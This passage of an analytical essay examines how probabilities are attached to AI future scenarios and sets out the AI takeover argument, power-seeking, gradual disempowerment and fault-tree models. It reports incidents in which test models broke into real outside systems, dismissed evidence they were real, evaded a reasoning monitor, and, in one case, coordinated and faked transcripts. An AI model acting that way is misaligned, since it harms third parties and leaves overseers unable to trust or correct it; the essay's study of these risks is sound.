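The last term can't exceed 1, so the combination can't be more likely than A alone. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%.

Yet readers tend to find a story more convincing when it has more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. The students then judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

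Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tested a version describing her as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% still made the error. The ambiguity seems to explain part of the result but not most of it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to scenario writing. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked some professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Other analysts estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each analyst saw only one version, so comparing the two couldn't have led anyone to read "suspension"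 as "suspension without an invasion". The invasion probably made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

The error became less common when Tversky and Kahneman asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. When they asked respondents to estimate the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Scenario teams could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures a story comes true.

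Added detail can easily make an AI scenario seem more likely, as it did with the Polish invasion. "AI systems control most of the world's electricity by 2045" may sound far-fetched. It sounds more reasonable if a series of blackouts first persuades governments to hand their grids to the only system that can balance them, but this second future is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, warns about a similar problem with rare disasters. If a set of scenarios includes the loss of a major ice sheet, readers may overestimate its likelihood because it is vivid and because they assume the developers included it for its likelihood.

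Taken literally, any detailed scenario has a probability close to zero. *Global-Change Scenarios* sensibly suggests treating each scenario as a "thick slice" of similar futures. Economic growth of 4% a year then stands for any high growth, and the slice can be likely enough to deserve attention. But this works only if readers know which details are illustrative. In the Centre for Future Generations' Hot War, for example, the invasion of Taiwan could be essential to the story or just one example of how a war might begin. The scenario is much less likely if the invasion is essential.

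### When multiplication misleads

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the conjunction rule to transformative AGI, which they defined as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten steps that all had to succeed by 2043, including making cheap robots, securing enough chips and power, and avoiding derailment by war or regulation. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, from 16% for running such an AI at under $25 an hour to 95% for avoiding a severe depression. Multiplying the ten estimates gave a 0.4% probability of transformative AGI by 2043.

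They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, and discuss two ways this can go wrong. One is to overlook other routes to the same outcome, which can make the outcome much more likely than any single route. A ten-step story of an AI takeover may have a probability of only 10%, but if there are two other routes with the same probability, and no two can happen together, the chance of a takeover is 30%.

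The other mistake is to ignore what success at one step would reveal about the next. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than they first seemed. If the chances for the six stages are instead 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the overall chance of winning is about 14%.

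Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided both mistakes. As a check, they used the same steps to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 and got 41%, so their method can produce high numbers. But the result is still very sensitive to a bias shared across the steps. If the true chance of failure at each step were half their estimate, the result would rise from 0.4% to about 12%. The ten estimates could easily all be wrong in the same direction, because the same two people made them, based on the same view of how fast technology moves.

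### Four boxes do not mean 25% each

People who have no probabilities for a set of scenarios often divide 100% equally among them. In a 2x2 matrix, this gives each box 25%, even if the two variables are correlated or one value of a variable is much more likely than the other.

In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show how arbitrary equal shares of probability can be. They list 22 ways the years to 2043 could go. Transformative AGI arrives in two of them and doesn't in the other 20, for reasons that include a pandemic, a war over Taiwan, and an aligned superintelligence that warns people to switch it off. Equal shares would give transformative AGI 2/22, or 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that someone could just as well list 20 futures with transformative AGI and two without, and get 91% for the same world.

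They compare the problem to a 20-sided die with hidden weights. One could put the chance of rolling a 20 at 50%, because the die either lands on 20 or doesn't, or at 5%, because it has 20 faces. Most people prefer 5%, because they have no reason to expect one face more than another. Future events don't come in a fixed set like the faces of a die. The 22 items on the list aren't even mutually exclusive, since a pandemic and a war could happen in the same decade.

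Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that transformative AGI is probably unlikely because many more paths fail to reach it than succeed. Their own example undermines this argument, because the number of paths depends on how much detail someone uses to describe each kind of path. Their ten estimates may be good evidence, but counting the paths adds no further evidence.

Probabilities derived from the sets of human-AI futures are just as inconsistent. One of Takahashi's four scenarios is a singleton, so a single dominant AI would have a 25% chance if all four were equally likely. Five of Tegmark's twelve scenarios could count as singletons, which would raise the figure to 42%. Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse has a 20% chance if their five worlds are equally likely, but 12.5% if each fork in their tree has even odds.

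Describing an outcome in more detail can have a similar effect on experts. In Philip Tetlock's scenario exercises, some gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

*Global-Change Scenarios* mentions an informal guideline among scenario developers against publishing an odd number of scenarios, because readers of a set of three tend to choose the middle one and treat it as a confident projection. An even number removes the middle scenario, but readers of a set of four may still assume that each has a 25% probability.

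### The dispute over attaching probabilities

Climate researchers have argued about this problem in public since 2001. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It assigned no probabilities to them and stated that there was no single most likely or "best-guess" scenario. The developers called the six most prominent scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely. Annual emissions in 2100 were about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the six and 5.2 billion in another, and people who had to plan sea walls or power stations wanted to know how likely each was.

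In May 2001, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) argued in *Nature* that people had to assess how likely global warming was before they could combat it. In July, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) took the opposite position in the same journal, calling for research on all the potential outcomes without guesses about which was most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC scenarios, so he was also defending his own report.

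Schneider (2006) later explained his reasoning more fully in *Climate Change*. Risk is probability multiplied by consequences, and policymakers need both. He accepts that probabilities about the future are always partly subjective, because nobody can observe the year 2100. But he wants experts to estimate them anyway and leave policymakers to decide which risks are acceptable.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) make the fullest case against assigning probabilities. They describe climate change as a problem of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. Experts can still produce probabilities, but the numbers may describe the world badly. Lempert and colleagues worry that decision-makers will treat these numbers as facts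 and find the experts whose numbers suit their own values most credible.

They also argue that demanding probabilities narrows attention. Analysts who believe their job is to reduce uncertainty may understate it, or concentrate on whatever they can measure most precisely. In AI, this could mean careful forecasts of test scores and much less work on how people might gradually lose influence over their institutions, which is harder to measure.

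Some objections apply specifically to scenarios about society. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, point out that people change their behaviour in response to information about the future, which makes that future very hard to predict. For example, an estimated 30% chance of an AI takeover might alarm governments enough to prevent one. *Global-Change Scenarios* replies that a scenario without a number could have the same effect. Robinson, who reviewed that report, defends scenario analysis without probabilities together with explicitly normative scenarios. The two are connected because people who work backwards from a future they want need to know how to bring it about, and its current probability may tell them little about that.

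The best argument for supplying probabilities is that readers will otherwise invent their own. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many users of the IPCC scenarios inferred probabilities by counting the scenarios, or assumed that every value in the range was equally likely. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, found the same habit among users of later scenarios. When they asked experts to compare ranges of emissions in 2100 two at a time, the experts clearly considered some ranges more likely than others. But the experts also disagreed widely, so no single set of probabilities represented their opinion, which is an argument against supplying one.

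To set priorities, readers also need some idea of how likely each scenario is. The EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) argues that without it, policymakers can't tell a remote possibility from "a clear and present danger". It adds that users of ordinary financial scenarios can form their own estimates from decades of market data. Users of climate scenarios don't have such data, and neither do the readers or writers of scenarios about superintelligence.

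Scenarios without stated probabilities still rest on judgements of likelihood. As *Global-Change Scenarios* notes, the developers of a set must have considered each scenario likely enough to be worth the time spent on it. The report finds the case for explicit probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity, and weakest when it is a complex narrative, since nobody can say exactly where one narrative ends and the next begins. It also finds probabilities more valuable when the audience is more diverse. Most AI scenarios are complex narratives, which weakens the case for probabilities, but anyone can read them online, which strengthens it.

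Scenario developers can help readers without giving a full set of probabilities. They can rank scenarios by likelihood or, as Dessai and Hulme suggest, combine scenarios with conditional probabilities. For example, an AI team could decline to estimate how likely superhuman AI is but still estimate the chance that people lose control if it arrives.

A decision may also depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a government can prevent only one of two AI disasters. The first would cause 1,000 units of harm. The second would cause 50 and has a 40% chance of happening, so its expected harm is 20. To minimise expected harm, the government should prevent the first disaster if its probability is above 2%. An expert who estimates that probability at 5% and one who estimates it at 60% should therefore recommend the same choice. Lempert and colleagues favour this use of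 probability, which doesn't require people to agree on a single estimate.

### How AI scenario writers divide

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations sided with Grubler and Nakicenovic and assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there. But readers can find hints about likelihood in the numerical projections it gave each scenario. For example, it projected that in its fastest scenario, Take-off, AI systems would score 1.21 at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of how well they do AI research. That was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the most extreme scenario began close to what forecasters expected.

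*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) combines a detailed story with separate probability forecasts of when its milestones will arrive. The forecasts show how confident the writers are about the dates, but they don't give the probability of the whole story, which must be far lower than that of any one milestone.

Sarma and colleagues take a position between these two in their 2026 report for RAND. They want governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to prepare for those that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging" without debating precise probabilities. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely. They also observe that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change it, so they recommend forecasts of what would happen under different policies.

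This works well as long as a government can afford to prepare for every scenario that meets the standard. A ministry with ten such scenarios and money for three can't choose sensibly among them without some view of which are more likely. If the report it relies on doesn't include one, officials will have to supply their own, as Schneider's side of the climate dispute warned.

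## What it means for AI to turn against its creators

Estimates of how likely AI is to turn against its creators may refer to five different scenarios. Suppose a government hands control of its electricity grid to an AI system built by a private company. The system might black out cities because it hates people. It might have no feelings about people, but cut off a hospital because that is the cheapest way to balance the load. It might seize the telephone network so that nobody can replace it before it finishes its work. It might black out the parliament because the company's chief executive told it to. Or people might lose control gradually, so that after forty years no engineer understands the grid, most of the electricity goes to data centres, and no minister can change this.

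### Five meanings

A hostile AI, as in films, wants to harm people as an end in itself. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that human-like portrayals of AI prevail there too. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* suggests that superintelligences may differ morally far more than humans do, so the worst could be more malicious than people can imagine. It states high confidence in this idea but acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for it.

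The main arguments that AI could take over don't depend on it being hostile. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises them as describing an AI that harms people "not out of malice" but as a step towards some other goal.

An indifferent AI harms people while doing its task because nobody told it to take that harm into account. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours, since that is the fastest way to run trials. A power-seeking AI harms people because they could interfere. It takes control of money, computers or weapons because these would help with almost any goal, so it would do this even if its task had nothing to do with people.

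An AI can also obey one creator against everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of expert views it calls the dominance doctrine. Supporters of this doctrine expect the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others, and they assume the operators will keep control of their system. Supporters of what the paper calls the extinction doctrine expect AI to progress about as fast and as far, but think the operators will lose control.

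People could lose their influence even if AI systems never disobey anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen because companies and governments no longer need people.

| Meaning | Does the AI disobey its operators? | Why people come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Yes | The AI wants to harm them |
| Indifference | Not necessarily | The task has costs that the AI ignores |
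| Power-seeking | Yes | They could interfere with the AI's goals |
| Obedience to one creator | No | The creator wants power over them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Institutions stop depending on them |

Several of these can happen in the same history. A president might use an obedient AI to take over a country, and the AI might later take over from the president.

### The takeover argument

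Most of the philosophical debate concerns power-seeking. The argument that it could end in a takeover has six premises.

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of their goals will differ from what people want.
3. Opposing people will help the systems achieve those goals.
4. The systems will be capable enough to succeed.
5. People will fail to correct them in time.
6. The loss of control will last.

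Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the argument differently. Its first two premises are that powerful AI agents will be feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Its last is that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true, so the conjunction rule applies to the result.

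Capable AI doesn't have to pursue long-range goals. A system can translate a contract and then do nothing until the next one arrives. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) grants that language models are not very goal-directed on their own, but notes that developers build them into larger systems that turn an objective into a plan and carry it out. Such agents can do the work of employees, so customers will pay for them. An agent that works for a day is far from one that plans for years, but people could create the second kind without intending to, because an instruction such as "keep this company profitable" has no end date.

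The second premise is plausible in a weak form, but the argument needs a stronger form that is hard to establish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but would be no cause for worry. A takeover requires a much larger error, such as an AI valuing human control so little that it would sacrifice that control for almost any gain. The standard examples of AI learning the wrong goal are far milder. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

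Thorstad adds that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This shows that the model can identify the right answer, but not that it would act on it. Tarsney relies here on the orthogonality thesis, which the paperclip machine illustrates. On this view, a very intelligent system could understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else. The model also gives up nothing by choosing the right answer in a conversation about tumours. Better evidence would come from watching what models do when the right answer conflicts with their task.

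The third premise depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Thorstad argues that people often move too quickly from this idea to predicting what an agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent may not pursue everything that is useful to it, and it may pursue some power without trying to disempower humanity. The takeover argument requires the strongest claim, that AI systems would try to disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish it.

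Tarsney defends part of the premise with a model of an agent whose goals are unknown. Suppose taking power would let the agent choose among three outcomes, and otherwise it would get a fourth. If we know nothing about its goals, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best, so the chance that taking power serves it better is 75%. With 999 outcomes against one, the chance is 99.9%. But if one option allows outcomes A and B while another allows C and D, we can't tell which gives the agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in this way. The prediction that an agent will seek power is therefore weak in many ordinary situations. It is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can choose any outcome has nothing to gain by giving up that choice.

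These calculations treat an AI's goals as random, but developers train AI so that its goals won't be random. An AI that strongly valued human self-government would rank every outcome it could reach through a takeover near the bottom. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the second. The usefulness of power matters little if training leaves AI with roughly decent values, but Tarsney's result is worrying if training leaves it with something close to arbitrary goals.

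*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers another objection: an AI may usually do better by specialising than by accumulating power, as most people get further by learning a trade than by plotting a coup. This is convincing for limited goals, such as proving one theorem, but less so for open-ended goals, such as earning as much money as possible, because vast resources would always achieve more than moderate ones.

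An AI could want power and still fail to get it. Intelligence doesn't produce factories or soldiers by itself, and Takahashi lists the time that physical experiments take among the constraints on a singleton. However, supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the leading country to widen its lead by automating AI research, then use its AI to design weapons and missile defences that no rival can match. If they are right about what an obedient superintelligence could do for its operators, a disobedient one could presumably do the same for itself. People who doubt that AI will ever overturn the military balance can reject both predictions. Carlsmith's version doesn't require a single dominant system, since many AIs that each gain some power could together leave humanity with none.

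A common objection to the fifth premise is that developers can stop a dangerous system when they train it, when they test it, when they connect it to the internet, or when somebody proposes to let it run something important. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. If each check independently missed a dangerous system 20% of the time, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time.

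But the checks may all fail for the same reason. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one precondition for disaster that some systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well whenever people examined it, and passing four tests would then be little better evidence than passing one. Checks that don't rely on the system's behaviour, such as limits on which computers it can reach, would still add protection.

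The decline of every empire so far may be a poor guide to whether a loss of control to AI would last. Kulveit and colleagues explain that even the worst regimes depended on people to grow food, collect taxes and guard prisons. Those people therefore kept some influence, and a regime that failed to meet their basic needs was likely to collapse. AI that could do all of this work would not have that weakness. It would also have a reason to protect its goals from change, although nobody knows whether it could do so for centuries.

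Lasting control by AI is not necessarily a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that some philosophers could deny that it is, for example because our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. This disagreement is about values, so evidence about AI systems can't settle it.

### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of information and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), had treated the cases known by then mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated.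 The September review concluded that this reasoning was biased, because the models tended to dismiss signs that the systems were real. It also found them reckless, because they continued with their task even when this could cause harm.

These findings bear most directly on the second premise, and they also weaken Thorstad's use of GPT-4o's answer as reassurance. In a separate business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical, so a model can give the right moral answer and still act against it. But the faults look like indifference, and their scale is far below what a takeover requires. The exercises had asked the models to attack something, and even Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour concerned Anthropic most, stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

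The review gives the third premise little support. In the four cases it covers, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, which the September review doesn't cover. But in the OpenAI incident that affected Hugging Face, many agents coordinated and some of the transcripts were faked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

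The incidents give the fifth premise some support. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that misconduct this serious was likely. An automated monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A system can therefore get past a check without intending to deceive anyone. On the other hand, people were correcting the systems, though only after the damage. Anthropic found the incidents, changed its tests and reported that the rate of misbehavior in a reconstruction was roughly 30% for newer models, down from 80%.

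### Joint conditions and alternative routes

The six premises form a single chain, but some links can come about in several ways. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) represents this with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how something like a nuclear power plant could fail. The disaster goes at the top and its possible causes go below, joined by AND if all of them must occur or by OR if any one is enough.

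In the fault tree, a catastrophe requires all six of the following conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, and somebody must build the "seed AI" that starts the process. Containment must fail, so that the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity. People must fail to make the AI's goals safe, and the AI must not make them safe on its own. Nobody must be able to deter the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

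Lower down, three routes to the seed AI are joined by OR: a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or some other method. Emulation requires three steps, joined by AND: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, but invented ones can show the difference between needing every condition and needing only one. If each of the three steps of brain emulation has a 50% chance of success given the steps before it, the whole route has a 12.5% chance. Suppose a new design has a 30% chance, other methods have a 5% chance, and the three routes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 42%. A perfect worldwide ban on brain emulation would lower it only to 33.5%, because the other routes would remain. By contrast, halving the probability of any one of the six joint conditions would halve the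 probability of catastrophe if the others stayed the same.

Barrett and Baum write "AND/OR?" in some places in the tree where they don't know which word applies. One of these places concerns four kinds of protection that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that remain stable as it improves, openness to correction while it improves, and any other measure. One of these may be enough, since people could fix the goals of an AI that accepts correction, or all may be necessary, since safe goals are useless if they later change.

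Suppose each of the four protections has a 30% chance of failing, independently. If any one is enough for safety, safety fails only when all four fail, with a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four are necessary, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Halving each protection's failure rate would still leave a 48% chance of failure in the second case. Researchers could therefore learn more by finding out how the protections depend on one another than by estimating each failure rate more precisely.

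The tree is useful for deciding where to intervene, but it covers only some of the ways AI could turn against people. Every path requires a self-improving AI to gain a decisive advantage, so the tree leaves out gradual disempowerment. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. If a superintelligence ruled kindly but against everyone's wishes, that would be a takeover in the sense used here, but not a catastrophe in their tree.

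### Who intends the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts futures in which AI contributes to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories, according to who intended the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, one or more individuals, an AI, or no one. It illustrates each category with a story.

In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than farmland, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a line, and one violation sets off a chain of automatic attacks that nobody can stop. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and tries to bargain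 with its private vaccine. In the story about individuals, people who want humanity to end rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works.

Only the last story has an AI that intends to turn against its creators. An AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee into stealing the code of a more general system. The two AIs seize control of the internet, and the humans who side with them win a world war. Once the AIs have an economy that doesn't need people, they use the remaining humans as raw material.

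In the three stories about human intentions, machines mostly do what people have asked, so labelling every AI-related extinction "AI rebels" would misdescribe most of the categories. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no remedies, but they stress that each category needs its own.

The taxonomy is presented as exhaustive, and its categories are kept exclusive by putting any future that fits several into the earliest one on the list. The boundary between intended and unintended killing is still blurred. In the story about unintentional killing, most people die of hunger, but robots also kill violent protesters as pests. The AIs in the last story harvest people for materials, which sounds closer to indifference than to a wish to kill. The taxonomy also leaves out every future in which humans survive without power, so it can't replace the five meanings of turning against creators.

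### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. This is partly because people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies have to pay people to work for them and offer things that people want to buy.

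If AI does the work more cheaply than people, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose customers to those that don't. Young people stop training for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes AI harder to replace.

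Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food and energy because machines can outbid them for land and electricity. Absolute disempowerment is plainly a disaster. People might not resist relative disempowerment, partly because it could be comfortable for a long time.

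Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to rely on laws or votes to protect their jobs, because the economy, politics and culture influence one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies increase their profits. Aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough to stop this, because each one could do what its operator wants while people as a whole lost influence.

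The economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe can keep growing indefinitely without serving the people in it. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also describes a slow path, but one that ends in a collapse from which society can't recover. Harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption would not end civilisation individually, but together they weaken society until a further shock causes the collapse. For example, a disinformation campaign might leave citizens unwilling to believe official warnings, so that a later attack on the water supply does far more damage.

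Both accounts depend on people not fighting back effectively. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. The critique describes a possible conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost work or freedom because of them. Countries would probably react differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

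People may also react before the technology arrives. The critique uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence. If enough voters believe that AI will soon leave them powerless, they may elect governments that stop AI development, which would make the prediction false.

This is a serious gap in the gradual accounts, but the historical examples don't show that resistance succeeds. Even by the critique's account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Whether people can stop gradual disempowerment may therefore depend on when they act. A strike by programmers could be powerful while companies still rely on them but useless ten years later.

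Even if the critique is right, the future may not be safe. Conflict could produce better laws, but it could also bring civil war, or a crackdown that leaves AI companies stronger than before. In the critique's account, gradual disempowerment might proceed for a long time before any revolt, and a takeover attempt by AI remains possible.

### One box, several problems

An analysis with four scenarios can easily combine all of these futures into one scenario called "AI rebels". That scenario then has a single story, usually about a disobedient superintelligence, and planners look for policies that would prevent that story.

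A switch that lets operators stop or redirect an AI at any moment would, if it worked, help against a power-seeking system and limit the damage from an indifferent one. It would also give a would-be dictator an army that never mutinies. An AI that refuses unlawful orders, as in Cascio's matrix, would obstruct the dictator, but a system that decides for itself which orders are lawful is harder to correct when it decides wrongly. Neither measure would slow gradual disempowerment, and reliable AI might speed it up, because companies would replace people with it sooner.

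Suppose a team gives the box a probability of 12%: 5% for power-seeking, 4% for one person or group using obedient AI against everyone else, and 3% for gradual disempowerment. A perfect switch removes the 5%. But if it also makes AI so dependable that the chance of a dictatorship rises from 4% to 6%, the total falls only to 9%. A minister who saw just the 12% and the story about a rebellious machine could reasonably have expected the switch to bring the total close to zero.

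The team could instead split the box according to who ends up in control: an AI, a few people, or nobody in particular. To prevent the first outcome, developers would need to give their systems goals they can verify and limit what those systems can reach. Preventing the second would require rules that stop any one person from commanding the most powerful AI alone. To prevent the third, governments would have to protect people's incomes and political influence while people still had the power to insist on it.

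## How imagining scenarios changes judgement

Splitting "AI rebels" into three scenarios can make rebellion seem more likely. Someone who estimated a 12% chance of rebellion might then consider the three scenarios one at a time, find each believable, and give each 8%. Their total would now be 24%, although they had learnt nothing new about AI.

Scenario planners more often claim that the method improves judgement. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, write that a small set of scenarios can help make up for narrow thinking and overconfidence. Two of the six authors, Paul Schoemaker and Shardul Phadnis, have tested the effect on confidence, with different results.

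### Imagined futures seem likelier

The psychologist John Carroll demonstrated a simple form of the problem in 1978. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he had asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then considered it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can picture it, and imagining a victory made it easier to picture, even though it gave participants no information about how anyone would vote.

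Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring the forecasts of political experts, found a similar effect among them. Experts imagined various ways Canada might break up in one exercise, and futures for the Japanese economy in another. According to figures from Tetlock's account on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. An expert who bet at those odds would pay $158 for a set of bets certain to return only $100.

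The total rises because the experts move from a vague possibility to specific versions of it. For example, Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta considers its options with the United States. Each version is vivid, and an expert thinking about one finds it hard to keep the others in mind. Violations of the conjunction rule can occur within a single story, but this error may become visible only when somebody adds up the probabilities of the different stories.

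Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but in the scenario exercises the foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dogmatically dismissed the strange possibilities.

LeCompte's review, which has the same title as Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that it grew with detail. When Tetlock confronted the experts with their inconsistent totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

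The foxes' correction can leave most of the distortion in place. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. After the exercise, she gives 30% to each of three kinds of breakup and 68% to Canada staying together, for a total of 158%. Dividing every number by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a breakup is now 57%, almost three times her original estimate.

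The exercises also made the experts less accurate, because they raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen. LeCompte describes this evidence as limited. It is weaker than the evidence from the totals, because a total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens, but the effect on accuracy depends on which subjects Tetlock chose. Canada stayed together, so anything that made a breakup seem more likely was bound to reduce the experts' accuracy. A similar exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have made them look far-sighted.

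AI scenarios have most of the features that made the effect worse. They are detailed, nearly all of them describe radical change, and many of their readers are specialists who take strange possibilities seriously. A reader who gives each of ten well-written endings a one-in-five chance has assigned them a total probability of 200%.

Imagining scenarios did help with one problem in Tetlock's work. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. According to LeCompte, exercises that took experts back to the actual conditions of the past partly corrected their memories of what they had predicted. But when the experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to much more than 100%.

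### Training forecasters to use scenarios

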